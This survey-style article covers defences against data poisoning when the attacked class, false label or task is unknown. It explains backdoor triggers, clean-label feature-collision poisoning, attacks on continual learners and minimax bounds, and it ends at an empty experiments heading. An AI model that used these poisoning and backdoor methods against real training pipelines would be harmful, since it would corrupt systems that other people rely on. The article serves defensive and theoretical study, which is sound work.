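# Defending against data poisoning when the attacker's target task and label are unknown

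## Poisoning attacks and what the defender does not know

In a data poisoning attack, someone changes or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model makes the errors they want. The attacker does not need access to the finished model or the computers that run it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Training sets have since grown far too large to check by hand, and much of their content comes from strangers. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned web images, by buying expired internet domains that the dataset still pointed to.

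### Turning airplanes into frogs

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to a class. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Suppose an attacker wants a model trained on CIFAR-10 to classify airplanes as frogs.

An attacker can copy a few hundred airplane photographs, paint a small white square in the corner of each, label them "frog" and add them to the training set. The model then learns to link the square to the label. It still classifies ordinary airplanes correctly, so its owner notices nothing, but it classifies an airplane with a white square in the corner as a frog. The square is the trigger, the pattern that activates the attack. The backdoor is the learned link between the trigger and the output,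 and it has no effect on inputs without the trigger.

Anyone who looked through those images would find airplanes labelled as frogs. Clean-label poisoning avoids this giveaway, because every poisoned image carries a label that a human inspector would accept. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to do it without any trigger. The attacker picks one airplane photograph t that the model will meet after training, and one ordinary frog photograph b. A computer then searches for an image x that makes

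‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

as small as possible, where f(x) is the network's internal description of an image just before it decides on a class. The second term keeps x looking like the frog, with β setting how strictly, while the first pulls its internal description towards that of the airplane. A human labels the result "frog", correctly. When the model learns to put x among the frogs, the chosen airplane, which now sits next to x, tends to go with it.

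How well this attack works depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a network that learned to tell dogs from fish by retraining only its last layer on 1,800 images. Adding one poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 attempts, each aimed at a different test image, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. These conditions favored the attacker because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image. When all layers were trained, on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

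Attacks like these are targeted poisoning, which aims to cause an error on particular inputs while leaving overall accuracy intact. Some authors use the term only for attacks without a trigger and list backdoors separately. Poisoning can also aim to make a model fail on most inputs. Ordinary accuracy figures barely change under a targeted attack, but they usually reveal this broader kind, as NIST points out.

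All of this work uses two quantities. The poisoning budget is the number or fraction of training examples that the attacker can change, written η when it is a fraction. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that receive the outcome the attacker wanted. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common budgets. A 1% budget can be a much larger share of a single class. In CIFAR-10 it is 500 images, and if all 500 are labelled "frog", they make up one in eleven of the images with that label.

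### Models that learn one task after another

Most published attacks assume that the victim trains once, on a fixed data set. In the real cases that NIST lists, the poison came after the model's release, and the attackers counted on further updates. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with users on Twitter, and the company took it down within a day of its release in 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware.

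Researchers in continual learning study such updates by training one model on a sequence of tasks while trying to keep what it learned from earlier ones. Training a neural network on a new task moves its weights away from the values that suited the old tasks, so performance on the old tasks collapses. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting.

Split CIFAR-10 is a standard test bed that divides CIFAR-10's ten classes into five tasks of two classes each. The model usually learns airplanes and cars first, then birds and cats, deer and dogs, frogs and horses, and finally ships and trucks. Each task has 10,000 training images. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) distinguishes three settings by what the model must do at test time, and the same five tasks can be used in all three. The table uses a photograph of an airplane as the test input.

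| Setting | Does the model receive the task's identity? | Question about the airplane | Wrong answers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Airplane or car? | 1 |
| Domain-incremental | No | First or second class of its pair? | 1 |
| Class-incremental | No | Which of the ten classes? | 9 |

The setting also affects what an attacker can do. An airplane can be misclassified as a frog only in the class-incremental setting. In the domain-incremental setting, all five tasks share two labels, so "second" means car in one task and truck in another, and a link between a trigger and that label can carry over from task to task. The task-incremental setting allows the most separation between tasks. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, note that one could even keep a separate network for every task, so that nothing is forgotten.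 Poison in one task then could not affect another, but the model would also lose the benefit of sharing what it learns across tasks.

Perhaps the most widely used remedy for forgetting is replay, which retrains the model on examples of earlier tasks alongside the new data. These examples may be stored originals, usually a limited number, or imitations produced by a generative model trained on the earlier data. Regularisation methods instead keep no old examples and penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This saves memory and protects privacy, but Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* that without the old data, the owner cannot track the model's performance on each old task.

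### What the defender may not know

"The defender does not know the target" can mean several things, and a defence that works under one meaning may fail under another.

The defender's most basic unknown is whether there is an attack at all. Most training sets are presumably clean, so a defence that runs every time must do little harm when there is no attack. Most of the papers surveyed by Abad and colleagues do not discuss how their defence affects a clean model.

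In continual learning, the defender may also not know which task the poison enters through. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, model a defender who does not know in advance which tasks the attacker will poison and can no longer access data from earlier tasks. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), the learner likewise has only the current task's data, any part of which may be bad.

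A defender who found which task's data had been poisoned would still not know which task or class the attack targets. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) poisoned the last of five tasks to cause errors on the first. If poison can harm the task it enters or any earlier one, five tasks allow fifteen combinations of poisoned task and target task. Within a task, the attack may affect inputs from one class or many. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), most backdoors in the literature are class-agnostic, meaning that the trigger causes the model to give inputs of any class the same wrong label. A class-specific backdoor is meant to work only on inputs from classes the attacker selected, but *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) describes models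 that also misclassified triggered images from other classes.

The defender also does not know which label the attacker wants those inputs to receive. With ten classes, a defender who must rule out every class-specific attack on a single class has to consider 90 ordered pairs of a true class and a wrong label. If the defender can assume the backdoor is class-agnostic, only the ten possible target labels remain.

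The attacker's target may be narrower than a class. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues targets a single photograph, which *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) describes as "known to the adversary but unknown to the learning algorithm". *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives an everyday example, in which a business plants fake likes and comments so that a social network recommends its content to particular users. A subpopulation attack falls between targeting a class and targeting a single input, because the adversary knows only the group from which the test input will come.

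Finally, the defender may not know what the trigger looks like. The attacker chooses its size, shape and position, and can use several triggers at once, each with its own label. Umer and Polikar used a frame of pixels too faint for people to see. If the attack has no trigger, searching for one will find nothing.

Papers usually assume that the defender knows something about the attack or the data. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume a defender who does not know whether there is poison, how much, of what type, with what trigger or towards which label, but who has the full training set and a small collection of images known to be clean. They also assume that the attack uses a single wrong label, so the method looks for classes that stand out from the rest. The defender in Han and colleagues does not know the attacked input, the label or the number of poisoned examples, but has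 a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned, and so already knows that an attack took place.

### Two meanings of "target class"

In these papers, "target class" can mean either the class the attacker wants misclassified or the wrong label the attacker wants the model to give. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), an attacker makes a car read a stop sign as a speed limit; the stop sign is the "source class" and the speed limit is the "target class". NIST also uses "target class" for the output label. Shafahi and colleagues use it for the input's true class, so when they try to make an airplane pass for a frog, the "target class" is the airplane. Umer and Polikar use "target" in both senses, with "target task" for the task that suffers and "target label" for the wrong answer. It is therefore worth checking which sense is meant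 when a defence such as *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* is said to work without knowledge of the "target class".

From here on, the attacked class or attacked task is the one whose test inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and the false label is the label the attacker wants those inputs to receive. In the running example, airplanes are the attacked class and "frog" is the false label.

### Who has to choose first

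The attacker chooses one target, which may be a task, a class or a single input, and concentrates the whole poisoning budget on it. The defender has to allocate effort before knowing the target. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) allows the attacker even more freedom, since the attacker may know the test example in advance, use the full budget on it, and choose different poison for the next one.

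In symbols, let A be the defender's whole training procedure, including any inspection of the data, and let t be the target. Let S′ be any training set that differs from the clean one in at most a fraction η of its examples. A defender who does not know t faces

min over A of max over t and S′ of the error on t,

and must find one procedure that holds up for every target. A defender who knew t could choose a different A for each, which is never harder and is often much easier. If the target were one photograph, for example, somebody could simply look at it and write down the right answer. The gap between the two problems is the price of not knowing the target.

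A blanket defence is one that the defender applies to every class, task or input because the target is unknown. How much this ignorance hurts the defender depends on whether they have to divide their effort among possible targets. Protecting all ten classes in a database with access controls takes no more effort than protecting one. But the defender may need different protective samples for different classes. These are training examples that the defender adds or alters to weaken a possible attack. For instance, images of airplanes with a white square and the correct label "airplane" may do nothing to protect trucks, so a defender with a fixed number of samples must spread them over everything that might be attacked.

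The defender also has an advantage, because the attacker must commit the poison before training begins. The defender can then inspect the data, including the poison, before training on it.

A certificate is a proof that no poisoning up to a stated size could have changed a particular prediction. For example, if a model labels a photograph "airplane" with a certificate for 20 images, an attacker could not have changed that label by altering 20 or fewer training images. The label may still be wrong, because the certificate proves only that such an attack could not have changed it.

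The other term, the VC dimension, written d, measures how rich a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that place a cut-off on a line and answer "yes" to everything on its right have d = 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never answer "yes" to the left one and "no" to the right one. Classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, and can label either side "yes", have d = 3. A richer class can fit more complicated patterns, including patterns an attacker has put in the data.

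## Proofs about a learner whose attacker knows the test input

A loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data cares about one prediction, the one on their own application, and the bank doesn't know which application that is. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives this example. It is one of a handful of papers on how well any training procedure can do against such an attacker. Some theorems in these papers give procedures with guarantees, while others prove a minimum error that no procedure can avoid.

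### The game

The papers analyse a game between an attacker and a learner (any training procedure). *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* describes the game in five steps.

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution over labelled examples. Every label is 0 or 1.
2. A training set S of n examples and one test example (x, y) come independently from that distribution. Here x is the input and y its correct label.
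3. The attacker sees both S and (x, y), and changes up to a fraction η of the training examples in any way.
4. The learner receives the altered training set S′ and produces a classifier. It sees neither the original data nor x.
5. The attacker wins if the classifier gives x the wrong label.

Letting the attacker pick the distribution is a way of asking for guarantees that hold whatever the data look like. The attacker does not pick the test input, however. It comes up at random, so the game measures how many ordinary inputs an attacker could reach if they turned out to be the target. Hanneke and colleagues call this quantity the adversarial risk. For a learner A it is

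the probability, over S and (x, y), that some S′ within ηn changes of S gives A(S′)(x) ≠ y.

The attacker can choose a different poisoned training set S′ for each test input x. An adversarial risk of 5% therefore means that for each of 5% of inputs, the attacker has some S′ that causes an error on that input. A single S′ need not cause errors on all of them.

An input counts towards the adversarial risk if the model gets it wrong without any poison, or if poison can change a correct prediction. The adversarial risk is therefore at most the learner's error rate without poison plus the share of inputs whose predictions poison can change. A good learner has to keep both low. One that always answers 0 is immune to poison, but it gets every input with a different label wrong.

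### Poison that shrinks as a share of the data

The earliest of these results assume that the attacker can change b of the n training examples, where b/n tends to zero as n grows (for example, b = √n). *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* proves that whatever a learner could learn without the attack, it can still learn with it. In the simplest proof, the learner trains on only a random subset of √(n/b) examples. If 100 of a million examples are poisoned, the subset has 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. As n grows, the subset gets larger and the chance of poison gets smaller, so the error tends to zero.

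This works only if the attacker cannot predict the subset. If the attacker can, the paper's defense is to train many models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, which also produces certificates.

Poisoning a fixed share of the data does much more damage, even when the share is tiny. The same paper gives an example with points on two circles in three-dimensional space, one directly above the other. Points on the upper circle have label 1, points on the lower circle have label 0, and the classifiers are planes through the point midway between the two centres. To cause an error on a particular point of the upper circle, an attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane then fits the altered data perfectly. With a budget of 1% of the data, the two arcs together hold about two thirds of a percent.

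The altered data look exactly like clean data from a world in which the tilted plane is correct, so a learner that would label the target correctly in that world must mislabel it in this one. Since the attacker could do the same to any point on either circle, the adversarial risk is close to 1 once there is enough data.

This applies to learners whose error on clean data would eventually fall to zero. A learner can avoid it by accepting some error on clean data. A robust learner must ignore any pattern supported by so few examples that an attacker could have faked it, so it will sometimes be wrong because the pattern was real. The later papers show how much error this adds.

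### When some classifier in the class is perfect

Hanneke and colleagues first consider the realizable case, in which some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data. The smallest adversarial risk that a learner can guarantee is then of order dη, where d is the VC dimension and η is the poisoning budget.

An example shows why no learner can do better. The training set has 50,000 examples, the attacker has a budget of 1%, or 500 changes, and the class can label ten points in every possible way, so d = 10. Nine of the points are rare, each making up 0.5% of the data, and the tenth makes up the rest. The attacker knows which point the test will use. If it is a rare one, it appears about 250 times in the training set, so the attacker can relabel every copy. The learner then can't tell whether the labels it sees for that point are genuine. The labels of the other nine points don't help,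 because the class allows every combination, so the learner can do no better than guess. Rare points make up 4.5% of test inputs, so its adversarial risk is at least about 2.25%.

For the matching guarantee, the learner splits the data into about 7ηn blocks, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. In the example, there are 3,500 blocks of about 14 data points each. The attacker's 500 changes can spoil at most 500 of the blocks, or one in seven. Each model is poor because it trains on so little data, but most of them are usually right about any given input, and the attacker cannot corrupt enough of them to reverse a clear majority.

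The constants are loose. The proven guarantee is 42dη, which already exceeds 100% for d = 3 at a budget of 1%. The proven floor is dη/32, and it stops rising at 1%. Hanneke and colleagues say they did not try to tighten the constants, and they leave the gap as an open question.

### When no classifier is perfect

In most real data the labels are noisy. Two applicants can fill in identical forms, and one repays the loan while the other defaults. Even the best classifier in the class then has some error, so the learner is judged by its excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best classifier. Theorists call this setting agnostic. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that the smallest excess error a learner can guarantee here is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For small budgets this is much worse than dη. If dη is 0.0001, for example, √(dη) is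 0.01.

The square root comes from a case with only one possible input, whose label is a coin toss that lands heads with probability p. The learner sees n tosses and predicts one more. If it knew p, it would always predict the likelier side. The attacker knows how the test toss will land and can change a fraction η of the n training tosses.

A learner that does well on clean data must nearly always answer "tails" for a coin that lands heads 40% of the time and "heads" for one that lands heads 60% of the time, since the wrong answer for either coin adds 20 percentage points of error. Its chance of answering "heads" must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 as the coin's chance of landing heads rises from 40% to 60%. If η is 1%, the attacker can make a coin look one percentage point more or less likely to land heads than it is. The range from 40% to 60% contains ten steps of two points each,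 so on at least one step the learner's chance of answering "heads" rises by roughly ten percentage points.

The attacker picks a coin in the middle of that step. If the test toss will be heads, the attacker changes tosses to make the coin look one point lower, and if it will be tails, one point higher. Either change makes the learner more likely to predict the wrong answer. Heads and tails are about equally likely, so the attack adds about five points of error. For a general budget η, there are about 1/√η steps, and the steepest climbs by at least about √η.

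### Ten coins

Now suppose there are ten coins, and each example is a toss of a coin picked at random. A class that can predict heads or tails for each coin separately has d = 10. With 50,000 examples, each coin has about 5,000 tosses. An attacker who can change 1% of the examples can change 500, and because they know which coin the test will use, they can corrupt about 10% of that coin's tosses. In general, an attacker who can corrupt a fraction η of all the data can corrupt a fraction dη of the data on one coin, and replacing η with dη in the one-coin result gives √(dη).

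That answer is right, but the argument has a gap. The attacker must choose the biases of all ten coins before finding out which one the test will use. If they give every coin the same awkward bias, say 53%, the learner could pool the coins. Nine of them still have their 45,000 original tosses, which show a bias of 53% no matter what the attacker has done to the tenth. Less obvious relations between the biases could also let the learner infer the tested coin's bias.

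Drawing each coin's bias independently at random fixes this, because the learner then can't learn anything about one coin from the other nine. But the attacker can no longer tailor the bias to the learner's steepest step, so the proof needs a single distribution of biases that is hard for every learner. For one coin and a budget of 1%, one such distribution sets the bias to 42%, 44%, 46% and so on up to 58%, all equally likely, half the time. The other half of the time, the bias is 41% or 59%.

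For a bias in the first group, the attacker moves the tosses by one point, as before. Tosses that look like a 53% coin may come from a 52% coin whose test toss is tails or from a 54% coin whose test toss is heads, and the learner cannot tell which. A learner that reacts strongly to small differences in the tosses does badly on these coins, while one that hardly reacts does badly on the 41% and 59% coins, which the attacker leaves alone.

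The paper proves that the excess error is at least √(dη)/36 in the worst case, which is 0.9 percentage points for ten coins and a budget of 1%. The upper bound is 36√(dη) log(e/dη), which drops below 100% only when dη is under about four in a million. The bounds therefore show how the excess error grows with d and η, but give little information about the accuracy of any particular model. Collecting more data at the same η does not remove the excess error, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which it is of order √(dη) at infinitely many training set sizes.

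### Why the learner has to be unpredictable

The √(dη) guarantee holds only for randomized learners. Hanneke and colleagues showed earlier that when no classifier is perfect, an attacker with a small budget can make any deterministic learner's error at least about twice the optimum.

One simple learner predicts whichever side of a coin came up more often in its training data. In 50,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is typically within a few hundred of 25,000 (the standard deviation is 112), so an attacker who can change 500 of the tosses can almost always reverse the majority. Since the attacker knows how the test toss will land, they can make the other side the majority, and the learner is wrong nearly every time. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

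A different rule does not help. Any sensible deterministic rule answers "tails" if every toss was tails and "heads" if every toss was heads, so at some probability of heads in between, it gives each answer half the time. A theorem by the mathematician Michel Talagrand implies that, at this tipping point, changing relatively few tosses is enough to reverse the answer for almost every sequence. With 50,000 tosses and 500 changes, the attacker can get the answer they want at least 98.6% of the time. The learner does best with a tipping point of 50%, where the lowest possible error rate is 50%, so an error rate near 100% is only twice as bad. If the tipping point were 30%, the learner would nearly always be wrong about a coin that it could predict correctly 70% of the time by always guessing tails.

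A random subsample fixes this. Suppose the learner draws 100 of the 50,000 tosses at random and takes their majority. On average, one of the 100 is poisoned. The number of heads in 100 fair tosses varies by about five by chance, so one changed toss reverses the majority only about 8% of the time. The attacker's 500 changes exceed the chance variation of 112 in the full data set, but one change is small compared with the variation of five in the subsample. The drawback is that 100 tosses give only a rough estimate of the coin's bias. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the subsample's majority is tails about one time in six, which adds 1.6 points of error. With a subsample of about 1/η tosses, the chance that poisoning reverses the majority and the error added by subsampling are both of order √η.

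Richer classes need something else, because a model trained on a small subsample can change completely when a few examples do. The learner in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* picks a classifier h at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−λL(h)),

where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong and λ sets how strongly the learner prefers accurate classifiers. Poisoning a fraction η of the data changes every L(h) by at most η, so it cannot change any classifier's probability by more than a factor of exp(2λη). With two classifiers to choose from and a budget of 1%, the paper's choice of λ makes that factor about 1.18. The method comes from differential privacy, a field that limits how far any one person's data can affect a published result.

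### An attacker who sees the random bits

All this seems to depend on keeping the learner's random choices secret. If the attacker sees which 100 tosses the learner will draw, they will make their changes among those tosses. Once the random bits are known, the learner is a deterministic rule, so it should be vulnerable to the attack on deterministic rules.

The learner can publish its random bits and lose nothing if it uses them differently. For any training set and input, it first computes the probability that the original random procedure would answer 1. It then compares that probability with a single number r, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and answers 1 if r is less than or equal to the probability.

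Suppose the correct label is 1, the probability on the clean data is 0.6, and the best available poison would lower it to 0.5. The poison changes the answer only if r lies between these two values, which happens one time in ten. An attacker who sees r knows whether the poison will work, but cannot make it work more often than if r were secret.

The learner is protected because the distribution is fixed before anyone draws r. An attacker who knew r from the start could choose a coin whose bias is exactly at the tipping point set by r, and would win nearly every time.

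### What it costs not to know the target

In these theorems, the attacker knows x and the learner does not, but the learner's ignorance of x contributes nothing to the factor-of-d increase in error.

A learner that knows the test input x in advance follows some rule that takes the altered training set and x and returns a label. A learner that doesn't know x in advance can apply the same rule to whatever input arrives, so it gives the same answer when x arrives. The smallest achievable adversarial risk is therefore the same for both. This is a deduction from the definition, which scores each input separately and lets the learner answer each one separately. The papers do not state it as a theorem.

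In the game with ten coins, a learner that knows the test will use coin seven still has 5,000 tosses of that coin, of which 500 may be false. Apart from which coin will be tested, it knows only what is in the training set, unlike a defender who can look at the target photograph.

Being told the test input might, however, help a learner that has to return a single member of the class, such as one straight line, because its answer at one input then constrains its answers elsewhere. For linear classifiers under this restriction, Hanneke and colleagues can only guarantee an error of order d³η, and they do not know whether the restriction forces the error to be that large.

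The factor of d arises because an attacker who knows the test input can concentrate the corruption on changing that one prediction. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) studies an attacker who can corrupt the same fraction of the data but does not know the test input, again assuming that some classifier in the class is perfect. The optimal error is 2η for deterministic classifiers and 1.5η for randomised ones, and neither depends on d.

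An attacker who does not know which of the nine rare points the test will use can make 125 changes at each of four, which leaves their labels evenly split and puts 2% of test inputs in doubt. An attacker who knows the test input can target whichever of the nine is used, so 4.5% of test inputs are in doubt. If there were a hundred rare points of the same size, the first attacker could still put only 2% of test inputs in doubt, but the second could put half in doubt.

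Not knowing the target puts the defender at a further disadvantage when they must protect each target in advance. Suppose the defender of the ten coins could have recorded tosses checked against the originals. Restoring all the data for a known target coin would take 5,000 checks, but a defender who didn't know the target would need 50,000 for the same assurance. The game doesn't include this kind of protection. Its learners process the data once and can then answer for every input, so the theorems don't measure how much a defender loses by spreading a limited number of protective samples over many possible targets.

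### How far the theorems reach

The results hold for two labels. With ten classes, an attacker may need the learner to predict one particular wrong label, which could be harder than causing an error of any kind. These bounds do not distinguish between the two goals.

The proofs also don't account for computing time. The learner behind the √(dη) guarantee has to weigh up a list of classifiers whose length can grow exponentially with the VC dimension d. For large neural networks, d is also too high for the guarantees to be useful. If a network can fit every possible labelling of its 50,000 training images, d is at least 50,000, and with a poisoning budget of 1% the guaranteed bounds on the error rate are far above 100%.

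The floors describe worst-case distributions, and a data set with well-separated classes may be much easier to defend. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* also studies a better-behaved distribution, in which the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the learner must return a linear classifier. The budget an attacker needs in this case shrinks as the square root of the number of dimensions grows, because in high dimensions almost every point lies close to the dividing plane. In 10,000 dimensions, a learner can protect 99% of inputs against a budget of about 0.002%, while a budget of 20% is enough to fool it on 99% of them. Most realistic budgets fall between these two figures. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) avoids worst cases by computing, for a specific data set and test point, upper and lower bounds on how robust a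 linear classifier's prediction is to changed labels.

Finally, the test input in this game arrives without a trigger, so the theorems do not cover backdoors. And the learner trains only once.

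## Proofs about a learner that meets tasks one after another

When a model learns one task after another, an attacker has repeated chances to poison it and can inspect it before preparing each new batch of poison. Hu and Duan work out what a defender can guarantee without knowing which tasks the attacker will poison. Their attacker wants to raise the model's error across all tasks rather than on one class.

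### The game

The results cover regularisation methods, which limit how far each new task can move the model's weights. After task t, the new weights w_t are the w that minimises

(average loss on the data of task t) + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1}).

The first term favors weights that fit the new data, and the second penalizes moving away from the old weights. The defender chooses only the matrix H_t, which sets the penalty for each direction of movement. If H_t is infinite, the weights can't change, so the model learns nothing from the new task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, showed that several known methods are special cases of this rule.

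The simplest such model is a single number, such as an estimate of the average price of a flat in some town, updated from each month's sales. The rule then becomes

new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × this month's average,

where a larger H_t means a c closer to 1.

The attacker sees the current model and the current data, and adds a perturbation δ_t to the data. The budget M limits the expected total squared size of the changes to one task. It differs from the budget η of the previous section, which limits how many examples the attacker can change. At each task the two sides play

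min over H_t of max over δ_t of the excess error of w_t, with E‖δ_t‖² ≤ M,

where the excess error is the amount by which the model's total error on all tasks so far exceeds that of the best single model. The defence succeeds if the excess error tends to zero as the number of tasks T grows.

Most earlier guarantees assume the attacker chooses all the poison before training starts. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) also drop this assumption in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. For learners that estimate a mean or fit a linear classifier, they compute upper bounds on the long-run damage from an attacker who watches the model and adapts.

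### Which attacks a defender can survive

Hu and Duan sort attacks by three properties. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below some fixed number. It is unbounded if the budget M for each poisoned task grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly. It is shifted if it moves the average of the data, and non-shifted if it only adds noise that averages out to zero.

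| Poisoned tasks | Size of each poisoning | Shifts the average? | Can a regularisation method guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes, by checking tasks against each other |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes, and a suitable H_t reduces the damage |

The two positive results come with further assumptions, described below.

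### Why frequent shifts defeat the learner

If an attacker adds £20,000 to every price in every month's sales, the data look exactly like honest data from a town where flats cost £20,000 more. A learner therefore can't give new data enough weight to correct a bad starting guess without also letting this attack push its estimate £20,000 too high. Hu and Duan's proof uses a one-number model like this one. In realistic settings, tasks differ for honest reasons, so a defender who filters out every lasting shift also stops the model from learning real changes.

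Noise without a shift has the same effect if it is large enough. More data doesn't help when the variance of the noise grows as fast as the number of tasks. Averaging 100 months cuts the variance by a factor of 100, so if the attacker adds noise of variance 100 to each month, the average still has a variance of 1, as it does with 10,000 months and noise of variance 10,000.

The theorem shows only that such problem instances exist, and in both of them the attacker poisons every task. Poisoning every tenth task also counts as frequent, but a learner that could see all the tasks at once could then defend well by using the median. Suppose the monthly averages are normally distributed and the attacker raises every tenth one by 100 standard deviations. The mean rises by 10 standard deviations, while the median rises by only about 0.14.

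In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020), Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues proved a general version for datasets that all come from the same distribution. Their learner keeps only the datasets that resemble at least half of the others. If the attacker controls fewer than half of the datasets, the learner's excess error tends to zero as each dataset grows. No learner can achieve this just by adding more datasets of the same size, but the lower bound they prove on the error is very low, at 0.0025% when 10% of the datasets are corrupted and each has 500 examples. A regularisation method can't compare datasets this way, because it has already discarded the old data.

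### Was it this task or an earlier one?

When poisoned tasks are rare, the defender can try to detect them and undo their updates. But an unusually large change to the model can come from either a poisoned task or an honest one that is correcting earlier poison. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, compare the network's internal activations before and after it trains on each task. They use one early task, which they assume is clean, to set a threshold, and restore the old weights if a later task changes the activations by more than that. If a poisoned task goes undetected, the method may flag the clean task that follows.

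Hu and Duan's task-to-task check uses the last two updates instead of one. Both depend on where the model stood before them, so a suitable combination cancels that starting point. In the one-number model, suppose the estimate always moves halfway towards the month's average. The detection score is then the size of

2 × (latest change) − (previous change),

which works out to the difference between the two months' averages. In the table below, honest months average £200,000 and poisoned months £280,000. All figures are in thousands of pounds.

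| Last two months | Estimate over time | Latest change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, honest, after earlier poison | 280 → 240 → 220 | −20 | 0 |
| Honest, poisoned | 200 → 200 → 240 | +40 | 80 |
| Poisoned, honest | 200 → 240 → 220 | −20 | 80 |
| Poisoned, poisoned | 200 → 240 → 260 | +20 | 0 |

The first and third rows have the same latest change, but only the third gets a high score. The defender can't use the score to distinguish the second row from the third, so after an alarm the defender discards both the honest task's update and the poisoned one and returns to the model from before them.

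For a model with many weights, say p, the two multipliers become matrices that depend on H_t and on how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Storing the necessary matrices exactly takes about 3p² numbers, or three trillion for a million weights. Keeping only their diagonals reduces this to a small multiple of p.

Hu and Duan prove a guarantee for this check in linear regression, *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) being one of several works to note that most theory of continual learning relies on such simplified settings. They assume that all tasks share the same correct weights and that the attacker changes only the labels. The excess error after T tasks is then of order

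K²/(εT),

where ε is the permitted chance of a false alarm anywhere in the sequence. Twice as many poisoned tasks therefore require four times as many tasks in total for the same bound. The alarm threshold rises with √T, which lets larger poison through in longer sequences, but the influence of any one task on the final weights falls as 1/T. The squared error that remains is thus of order T/T², or 1/T.

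The fourth row of the table shows that two neighbouring tasks with the same shift cancel out in the score. This is a weakness, because the check then has to catch the poison where a run of such tasks begins or ends. The proof bounds the damage from each poisoned task using that task's own contribution to the score, and doesn't separately treat neighbours whose contributions cancel.

### Preparing every task for noise

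If the attacker poisons nearly every task, discarding suspicious ones would leave almost nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan's second defence keeps every task and chooses H_t as if all of them were poisoned. It applies to bounded noise with no shift.

For any fixed H_t, the attacker gains most by putting all the noise in the direction where the model is most sensitive to it. The defender therefore makes the model move less in the most sensitive directions, until the attacker gains equally from any of them. Directions where the attacker would gain less than this need no extra protection.

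Suppose the model now keeps separate estimates for the north and south of the town, and a month's data contain nine sales in the north and one in the south. Each estimate starts with an expected squared error of 1, each sale has noise of variance 1, and the attacker's budget is M = 10. Without an attack, the best learner moves its northern estimate 90% of the way towards the northern average and its southern estimate 50% of the way towards the southern sale. An attacker facing this learner would put all the noise into the southern sale. Hu and Duan's formula reduces the two movements to 55% and 18%, where noise does equal damage in either part of town.

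| | Total squared error, no attack | Total squared error, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the month's data | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| After learning, H_t chosen for clean data | 0.60 | 3.10 |
| After learning, H_t chosen for an attack | 0.94 | 1.27 |

Under attack, the unprotected learner does worse than if it had ignored the data. The protected learner still improves, but because it defends every task, its error in a clean month is more than 50% larger than it needed to be.

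Hu and Duan compare their defence over many tasks with the H_t that Zhao and colleagues proved best for clean data. In a special case where the same directions need protection throughout, both methods' bounds on the damage from the attack shrink as M/T, but the new defence has a smaller multiplier. The older method's multiplier depends on the single worst direction, while the new defence spreads the sensitivity over all the protected directions.

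### Experiments with 100 tasks

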